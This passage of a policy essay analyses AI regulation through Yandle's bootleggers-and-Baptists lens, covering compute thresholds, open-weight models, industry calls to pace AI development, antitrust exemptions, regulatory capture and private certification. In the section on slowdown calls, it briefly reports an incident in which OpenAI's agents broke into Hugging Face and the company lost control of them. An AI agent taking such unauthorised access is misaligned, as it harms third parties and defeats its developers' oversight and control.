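The protection for small companies can weaken over time, though. If the cost of computing fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost less than $25 million after five years, and a well-funded start-up could cross the threshold. One remedy is to raise the threshold over time, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes the diffusion rule's threshold as adjustable. Another is to add a revenue test, as California did in SB 53. A revenue test also exempts a start-up that gives away a very large model and earns little from it, though it wouldn't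 exempt Meta.

Large open-weight releases may cross a fixed threshold sooner. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters used per token and the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a hypothetical open model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold but well below California's threshold of 10²⁶. If the developer quadrupled its computation every year, it would pass California's threshold in about 15 months.

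Once open models reach the threshold, the effect on their developers depends on whether the duties continue after release, when an open-weight developer can't fulfil them. A closed developer might therefore support a threshold that burdens only itself today because it expects the threshold to cover its open competitors later. It might also support the threshold because it believes the largest models are the most dangerous. Either reason would lead to the same support, so the duties it favours for models above the threshold are better evidence of its motives.

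The mandatory testing that Amodei proposed in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is an example. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) lists the four dangers the testing would cover: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. This accusation is weak for start-ups, because the threshold would exempt most of them, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for small companies away from the frontier. It is stronger for very large open models, because the tests might be harder for them to pass.

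### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, four days after the open-weights letter, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems might soon do much of the research that produces the next AI systems, and that competition would keep any company from slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

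The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog. The next day, Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He cited the growing use of AI in AI research and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his plan as three escalating steps. The first would put independent evaluators inside the leading companies, with employee-like access. The second would coordinate the pace of progress within the industry, and the third would extend cooperation internationally. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid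 Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

Mark Zuckerberg did not endorse it. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. He distinguished between refusing to build better cars and refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe, according to Clubic's French report *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Trump called the safety concerns a "hoax" and criticised attempts to limit AI development, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

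### A cartel, or a race that nobody can leave alone?

Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said they were looking for a pretext to build a cartel. The two companies could profit from agreeing to slow down even if prices stayed the same. Suppose two leading developers each plan to spend $20 billion on their next models, mostly to avoid losing customers to each other. If both spend half as much, each saves $10 billion and neither falls behind the other. If only one cuts its spending, it may lose far more than $10 billion in sales.

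Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone is better off if they all hold back, but each is tempted not to. Axios used the term to explain why no company can slow down alone, even if it is frightened of its own technology. But firms in a price-fixing cartel are in a prisoner's dilemma too, so knowing that developers want an agreement isn't enough to tell whether they want it for safety or for money.

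A stronger reply to the cartel charge is that the leading companies have the most to lose from a slowdown. Open models are only about four months behind, so the leaders would lose their advantage if they stopped for six months and everyone else continued at the same speed. Open developers would probably slow down too, because some of them learn from closed models by distillation, but an agreement that restrains only the leaders would still be a weak cartel.

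To profit for long, the leaders would also need to hold back their followers, either by including them in the agreement or by depriving them of chips. Amodei wants both international cooperation and chip controls. A cartel would need these measures, but so would anyone who sincerely feared the technology, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a follower builds it.

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, and slowed other development while its competitors continued. This sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. However, OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents, so continuing as before could have hurt the company too. OpenAI and Anthropic had also filed confidentially to list their shares. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Knowledge, as saying that companies are sometimes cautious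 before a listing because they doubt investors' support.

Some cooperation could hurt open developers without slowing the leaders. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already share safety tests and commit to similar limits on deployment. A company that helps set such a limit can influence when a competitor's model passes it. If the limit required safeguards that users can't remove, open-weight models would fail however slowly developers trained them.

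### The request for an antitrust exemption

American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act, forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this ban might rule out a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that joint safety work could prevent a race to the bottom, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny discourages such work. It also cites a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI made that promise in 2018, long before ChatGPT, and has never had to act on it.

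In his September essay, Amodei asked for a waiver to let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its current talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not require a waiver, but those talks seemed to be about safety measures rather than a slower pace.

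Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports similar doubts from across the political spectrum. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under Biden, said the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* adds that some smaller technology companies feared a waiver would strengthen the largest ones.

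Kanter's answer works well for sharing test results or warnings about attacks, but an agreement to slow down is harder to defend. Bergmayer says that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run and that the law protects such agreements.

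Cooperation for a good purpose can go wrong. Several car makers, for example, worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to clean them more than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

Banks and the Democratic senator Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower protection, for AI companies that share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Senators had added it to the annual defence bill by September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The protection would help closed developers act together against distillation, but it would not let them agree to slow the pace of training.

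### Antitrust protection in exchange for open models

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, wants to make open releases a condition of antitrust protection for AI developers. A company that claimed the protection could cooperate with its competitors on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. It would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation. Many hosts could then compete to offer American open models, as they now do with Chinese ones.

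Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had proposed something similar without the exchange. They would require large developers to release small "analog" models, which are scaled-down versions of their best closed models, so that outsiders could study their safety. The Manhattan Institute cares more about competition with China, so the open models in its proposal would have to be good enough for customers to choose them.

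In Yandle's terms, the exchange would make the bootlegger give back some of its gain. A developer that wanted protection only to weaken open competitors would have to create new ones. But a developer would accept only if the protection were worth more to it than the sales it would lose. If Lehane and Kanter are right that safety cooperation is already legal, OpenAI has little reason to accept. A company that wanted to negotiate a joint slowdown would have more reason, but the proposal would protect cooperation on security, not on pace.

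The evaluations could also cause trouble, because each release would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and unlikely to reveal the developer's secrets. The institute believes such models are possible but concedes that the range may be narrow. A developer that didn't want to release anything could benefit from a strict evaluator.

### How the campaigns do on the five checks

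| Check | Diffusion rule | GAIN AI Act | Remote-access rule | Agreed slowdown with an antitrust exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere public demand | Yes, from security officials | Yes, from security politicians and a safety group | Yes, from security officials | Yes, from more than 1,000 employees, though they work for the companies |
| A firm that gains | Anthropic perhaps, but closed models needed licences | Amazon and Microsoft clearly, Anthropic probably | Closed developers, and American cloud companies in part | Leading developers, if their followers slow down too |
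| Money, lobbying or drafting | Anthropic's formal support | Lobbying by Microsoft and Amazon | None visible | Requests to Congress and regulators |
| Better result with both groups | No, withdrawn | No, left out of the defence law | Unknown | No general exemption |
| Details that follow the gain | No, open weights were exempt | Fairly strong, in the clause on trusted entities | Mixed, with one exemption for American companies | No text for an agreed slowdown |
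| Position in late 2026 | Formally repealed | Not enacted | In force since 19 November | Narrow protection for sharing information, added to a defence bill |

The GAIN AI Act fits Yandle's pattern best, but the companies most likely to profit from it were chip buyers, and open models were a side issue. The act also failed, while the remote-access rule took effect without visible support from companies that stood to gain. In Arkansas, by contrast, money from liquor stores usually accompanied success. On chips, Nvidia had as much reason to spend as its opponents did, and the strictest rule came just after it lost Huang, its best advocate. The scandal that removed him also gave officials a new security reason to act, so we can't tell from the timing how much Nvidia's lobbying had held them back.

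## Does such an alliance make a policy bad?

People who object that a rule makes money for its supporters may mean that the profit proves the case for the rule false, that a profiting firm's support is evidence against the rule, or that the firm has changed the rule's text for the worse. Profit can't prove a case false. The other two claims can be true, but they need more proof than the fact that somebody gains.

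### Why profit doesn't refute an argument

Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of the interests of the person who makes it a circumstantial ad hominem. Suppose a developer of closed models supports a testing bill, then sells its AI business the day before the vote. If the developer's expected profit made the bill bad, the sale would make it good, even though the bill's text and the danger from the models had not changed.

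Inferring that a policy is bad because a supporter profits from it would also rule out too many policies. In 2026, closed developers stood to gain from a ban on Chinese open-weight models, while chip makers and hosting companies stood to gain if there was no ban. By this reasoning, both banning the models and leaving them alone would be bad.

A supporter's interests matter when an argument rests on their word. Anyone can check the claim that a developer can't recall published weights, so it makes no difference who says it. But if a developer says its unreleased model could help someone make a dangerous virus, outsiders can't check this without access to the model. The developer's interest is a good reason to ask for an independent test, though not to assume the claim is false.

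### How much should an endorsement count?

A firm's endorsement is evidence against a rule only if the firm endorses bad rules more often than good ones. Suppose a proposed rule has a 0.4 chance of being good before anybody takes a position on it. If a firm endorses a fraction g of good rules and a fraction b of bad ones, the chance that a rule it endorses is good is:

0.4g / (0.4g + 0.6b)

If 40 of 100 proposed rules are good, a firm that profits from good and bad rules alike and endorses 70% of each will back 28 good rules and 42 bad ones. An endorsed rule still has a 40% chance of being good, so the endorsement is no evidence of whether the rule is good, however much money the firm makes.

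A different firm likes any rule that hampers its competitors, but it likes good rules less because they tend to impose strict duties on it too. It endorses half of the 40 good rules and 80% of the 60 bad ones, or 20 good and 48 bad, so its endorsement lowers the chance that a rule is good to 0.29. A firm that usually loses money from regulation might endorse 30% of the good rules and only 10% of the bad ones, or 12 good and 6 bad, so its endorsement raises the chance to 0.67.

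| Firm | Good rules endorsed | Bad rules endorsed | Chance the rule is good if the firm endorses it | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits either way | 70% | 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Likes rules that hamper competitors | 50% | 80% | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Endorses against its interest | 30% | 10% | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The last column is easy to overlook. If a firm usually supports bad rules, its refusal to support a rule is some evidence that the rule is good.

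Nobody knows the real rates for AI companies, because they have taken positions on too few bills and people disagree about which of those bills were good. It can also be hard to tell whether a bill serves a firm's interest. Anthropic's cautious letter about SB 1047 looks like an endorsement against its own interest, unless the company expected something stricter if the bill failed.

Counting endorsements can also mislead. If three firms of the second kind endorsed a rule for unrelated reasons, the chance that it was good would fall to 0.14. If all three endorsed it because they sell the same product, the second and third endorsements would add almost no evidence, and the chance would stay near 0.29. For the same reason, the hundreds of companies that signed the 2026 letter in favour of open weights provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent judgements would.

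You usually learn more about a bill by reading it than by knowing who supports it. Suppose a rule has a 40% chance of being good if no firm has taken a position, and a 29% chance if a firm that likes to hamper competitors has endorsed it. If an independent review approves 90% of good rules and 20% of bad ones, passing it raises those chances to 75% and 65%. The endorsement is still evidence against the rule, but it is weaker than the evidence from the review.

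### Scrubbers and sulphur

The 1977 scrubber rule, which Yandle thought deserved the bootlegger-and-Baptist award for its decade, shows how influence can make a rule's text worse. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler subtitled their book about it, *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), with a description of the outcome as a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers".

The 1971 federal standard allowed a new coal-fired plant to emit up to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in its fuel. A plant could meet that limit by burning low-sulphur western coal, but the 1977 law also required new plants to remove a percentage of their sulphur. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later set that percentage between 70% and 90%, with the lower figure for cleaner coal.

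Suppose, using invented numbers, that eastern coal emits 4 pounds of sulphur without a scrubber and western coal emits 1 pound. A scrubber that removes 90% of the sulphur from eastern coal eliminates 3.6 pounds, while one that removes 70% from western coal eliminates 0.7 pounds. If the two scrubbers cost the same, the western one still makes its plant cleaner, but each pound it removes costs about five times as much.

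Ackerman and Hassler also objected that the rule did not cover old plants. Scrubbers made new plants more expensive, so power companies had a reason to keep their old, dirtier plants running longer. The EPA expected power companies to spend tens of billions of dollars on pollution control under the new standards by 1995. By the agency's figures, power plants emitted about 17.3 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1980 and 15.7 million in 1990.

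In 1990 Congress capped total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants, including old ones, and let companies choose how to meet the cap. Many switched to low-sulfur western coal. Emissions fell to about 10.2 million tons by 2005, although cheaper rail transport had also made western coal more attractive.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the danger for about a decade after scientists first warned of it in 1974. In 1986 it publicly supported an international limit. In 1988, soon after a scientific panel reported new evidence of ozone loss, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

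DuPont could afford limits on CFCs better than most producers. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of its revenue, and the company was well placed to sell the more expensive substitutes. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that commercial strategy explains much of DuPont's change of mind. This makes DuPont a plausible bootlegger, alongside environmental groups and atmospheric scientists as sincere Baptists.

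The resulting treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, has been very successful. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports an EPA estimate that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The forecast runs far into the future and is very uncertain, but the benefits would exceed the cost even if they were a hundredth of that size. According to the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment, countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, and the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040 and over the Antarctic by about 2066.

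The treaty had a drawback that the estimate didn't include. Some of the substitutes that DuPont and its competitors sold are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce those too.

### Why one rule worked better

Both rules had sincere supporters and companies that profited, so the existence of an alliance can't explain the difference. The design of the rules explains more of it. The Montreal Protocol weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys and limited the total, so producers could choose how to cut and competitors could sell their own substitutes. The scrubber rule required plants to use a particular kind of method, which removed the incentive to burn cleaner coal.

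DuPont profited by replacing a harmful product with a less harmful one, whereas eastern coal producers profited by continuing to sell the dirtier fuel. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, which reduced leakage.

A rule that required every AI company to monitor all use of its model would resemble the scrubber rule if other methods could prevent the same harm, because it would shut out open weights needlessly. A limit on the harm itself would let open and closed developers look for their own ways to meet it. The limit would still exclude a dangerous open model that couldn't meet it by any method, but the danger would explain that exclusion better than a closed developer's influence would.

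Supporters who stand to profit from a good rule can also help it pass. Lee makes this argument in a 2015 Cato Institute article about public goods, such as clean air and national defence. People benefit from these goods whether or not they pay, so most put little effort into asking for them, and politicians hear too little about them. Companies that would profit make up for this by pressing politicians to act, but they also steer the policy towards measures that cost more and achieve less. Lee concludes that we can't know in advance whether their influence leaves the public with more or less of such a good.

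### What would prove capture?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a high standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They define capture as a process in which an industry intentionally and repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest requires, specifically enough for others to dispute it, and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They also have to show that the industry tried to bring this about and that its efforts could plausibly have done so.

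The scrubber rule meets this standard fairly well. The public had an interest in removing as much sulphur as possible for the money, but the law departed from that in a way that suited eastern coal interests, which had lobbied for it. The Montreal Protocol doesn't meet the standard, because DuPont's preference moved policy towards the public interest.

Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule less useful, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule. They add that an industry can capture policy by weakening rules it dislikes, as well as by obtaining rules that keep competitors out.

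By that standard, the amendments that weakened SB 53 look more like capture than its passage does. But a critic would still have to show that the public needed the independent audits that legislators removed, and people who think the science of auditing is immature would disagree.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite Carpenter's point that a rule may match a group's wishes even if the group hasn't captured the regulator. By contrast, Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), urge policymakers and the public to treat capture by AI companies and governments as an emergency. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases, according to the AI Accountability Lab.

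Those cases are worth investigating, but Carpenter and Moss's standard requires more than fitting a pattern. The articles also cover events that attract both lobbyists and reporters who write about lobbying, so they can't show how common capture is in AI policy generally.

### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States. They excluded anyone who worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

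| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for laboratories, professorships or computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |
| Status | 7 | Treating people who build AI as the only real experts |
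| Influence on the media | 7 | Shaping news coverage that officials read |

Most interviewees didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had. The interviewees mainly feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said that AI companies weren't yet trying to build such barriers because they hadn't managed to commercialise their products. The other thought regulatory barriers made no difference when a training run cost a billion dollars.

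The first of those reasons is weaker now that the leading developers have large businesses to protect. The second doesn't account for foreign developers and companies that adapt or host existing open models, none of which need to pay for such a run in the United States. Another interviewee gave an explanation closer to Yandle's theory, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do so that they avoid new costs and their competitors have to catch up.

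Either side can use these channels. Interviewees mentioned Mistral's lobbying in Europe and the argument that open source drives economic growth, as well as closed developers' voluntary safety policies. One pointed out that a company can fund academics who sincerely agree with it, without needing to change anyone's mind. This is the same kind of subsidy that Shogren described.

Accusations of regulatory capture can serve a company's interests. Wei and colleagues question whether some businesses make them sincerely, and cite Andreessen's essay as one example. They also warn against declaring that an industry has captured a policy while people are still debating the policy.

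Seventeen interviews are enough to identify ways of exerting influence, but not to measure how well each one works. The interviewers found some of their experts through personal referrals and finished before the state laws and election spending of 2025 and 2026.

Public records allow a check on one of the channels. If companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, their written comments on proposed rules should contain a lot of it. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Comments from universities, civil-society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. So there is little sign that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators. They may not need to, since they can make their case in private meetings and trade associations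 cite laws and government sources on their behalf.

### Is private governance harder to capture?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses Yandle's model to argue against government regulation of AI safety. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere. But it argues that leading developers are under pressure from competitors, and that rules burdening newcomers would relieve that pressure. It notes that the price of a model of given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that five or six companies have taken turns in the technical lead. It adds that officials depend on the leading developers for expertise, and that public fear of AI gives those developers a respectable reason to ask for such rules.

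R Street therefore prefers private governance, in which developers, users, insurers and standards bodies make and enforce rules among themselves. It expects these rules to suit particular kinds of model better than a single law could. If several organisations offered certification, one that approved unsafe models would lose its reputation and then its customers.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture and that the resulting rules could cause serious injustice. He also reviews and criticises several proposed remedies. His argument supports caution in designing rules, but it doesn't establish that private rules would be better.

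R Street says safety laws create opportunities for capture regardless of how large the risks of AI are. That may be true, but the case for private governance still depends on the size of the risks. If a disaster is unlikely and would be small, avoiding capture may matter more than enforcing the rules strictly. If a disaster could kill millions of people, even a partly captured law might be better than a voluntary standard that the most reckless company can ignore.

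Private governance also depends on the leading firms. Wei and colleagues list private regulators among the bodies through which an industry can influence policy. A certifier would need the developers' technical knowledge, as a government agency would, and usually their fees too. If it had five customers paying equal fees, it would lose a fifth of its income when one left. Reputation is a weak safeguard against rare disasters, because a lax certifier could collect fees for years before anything went wrong. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as an example of private governance that works, whereas Yew and Judge cite the agencies' record before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning.

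The organisations that might run such a system already have close ties to the companies. Lawfare proposes turning an industry body into a federally supervised regulator, as the US does for brokers. It suggests building on the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include every major frontier developer except xAI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark returned to their 2020 proposal for a market of private regulators. At the time, Hadfield held posts at both OpenAI and her university, and Clark worked at Anthropic. Their affiliations don't make the proposal wrong, but people who distrust licences because OpenAI asked for them should be equally suspicious here.

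Hadfield and Clark recognise part of the problem. In the 2026 journal version, they write that relying too heavily on industry for technical standards leaves important value judgements to people who don't answer to the public. They want elected governments to set the goals and private regulators to work out how to meet them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make certification voluntary. Like the original SB 813, it would protect certified developers from some lawsuits, in this case those over customers' misuse of a model. Fathom promotes a similar arrangement in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, saying it would give companies a trusted signal and "legal clarity". Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the proposal.

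Under Ball's proposal, private certification could put open models at the same disadvantage as a government licence would. Ball suggests monitoring how people use a model as one safeguard, but admits that open-weight developers often can't do this. He thinks the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweigh their extra risk for now, and would let the governance system decide whether that changes. But if a private body required monitoring, closed developers could earn protection from lawsuits while open developers would remain exposed.

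AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most current proposals, developers would choose and pay the bodies that certify them. It describes several proposals that have made progress, including the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and a new Connecticut law that lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a pilot scheme. Connecticut's certificates would help a company in court but would not protect it completely.

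AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a better reason to be strict than a certifier. But insurers may be unable to cover a very large disaster, and they might charge open-weight developers more because nobody can monitor the copies. A developer that gives its model away might have no revenue to pay the premium.

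Relying on ordinary courts is another way to avoid industry-specific rules. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the existing law of injury, fraud and defective products can deal with most harms from AI, and that new statutes tend to entrench large companies. Yandle similarly argued that polluters can't easily build a cartel around court decisions, because judges are unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. However, courts usually act after someone has been harmed, and a lawsuit can't compensate people for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer. Private certificates that block lawsuits would also weaken this alternative.

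The danger of capture is a reason to ask who pays the overseer, who can replace it, and whether open developers have any way to comply. Moving oversight from the government to a private body does not by itself resolve these questions.

### A profitable rule can still do good

Suppose a rule limiting the release of open weights moves $4bn a year from customers and open developers to closed labs. It also destroys $1bn of useful activity, such as products that nobody builds because models have become too expensive. In return, it averts $2bn of expected harm. The $4bn is a loss for the people who pay it and an equal gain for the labs that receive it, so it cancels out of the total (in billions of dollars):

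−4 + 4 − 1 + 2 = +1

The rule makes society $1bn better off, even though closed labs gain far more. If foreign developers keep releasing similar models, so that the rule averts only a third of the harm, the benefit falls to $0.67bn. The cost is still $1bn, so the rule leaves society $0.33bn worse off. It would have to avert half of the harm to break even.

The transfer is $4bn in both calculations, so we can't use it to judge whether the rule does good. In practice, leakage would probably reduce the transfer too.

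Expected harm is the hardest number to estimate. The $2bn benefit might come from reducing the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Someone who thought the rule would reduce the chance by only 0.05 points would put the benefit at $0.5bn and conclude that the rule did more harm than good, even without any leakage. People who disagree this much about the danger will disagree about the rule, whatever they think of the companies that support it.

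The transfer still matters for fairness. If all the averted harm would have fallen on people outside the closed labs, those people gain $2bn in safety but lose $5bn through higher prices and reduced activity. They end up $3bn worse off, while the labs are $4bn richer. The government could tax the labs $3bn and give the money to those people, which would leave the labs $1bn ahead and nobody worse off. Without such a tax, the losers have a legitimate complaint, even though the rule does good overall.

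Market power also matters, because closed labs could use the extra profit to buy competitors or influence the next law, and customers would have fewer alternatives if a lab treated them badly. If these effects make products worse or slow innovation, they should be counted as costs along with the $1bn of lost activity. Lobbying can add to the costs too, and it would use up the rule's whole benefit if the labs and their opponents spent more than $1bn a year on lawyers and campaigns to fight over the $4bn.

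We should compare the rule with better versions of it as well as with having no rule. A more carefully written version might move $1bn to the labs, destroy $0.3bn of activity and avert $1.8bn of harm, for a net benefit of $1.5bn. If the labs had lobbied successfully against this version, Carpenter and Moss would call the result weak capture, since the public would be $0.5bn worse off than under it but still better off than without a rule. In the example with foreign releases, the rule does net damage even if no company influenced it, so a bad rule doesn't prove capture.

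A rule that starts out useful may also be hard to repeal once it does harm. Lee's article describes a 1975 argument by the economist Gordon Tullock that competition often eliminates the special profits from a rule, for example when investors pay more for shares in the companies it protects. The new shareholders earn only an ordinary return, but they would lose heavily if the government abolished the rule, so they defend it. If foreign open models made a limit on American ones pointless, the owners of closed labs could still stand to lose billions of dollars from its repeal.
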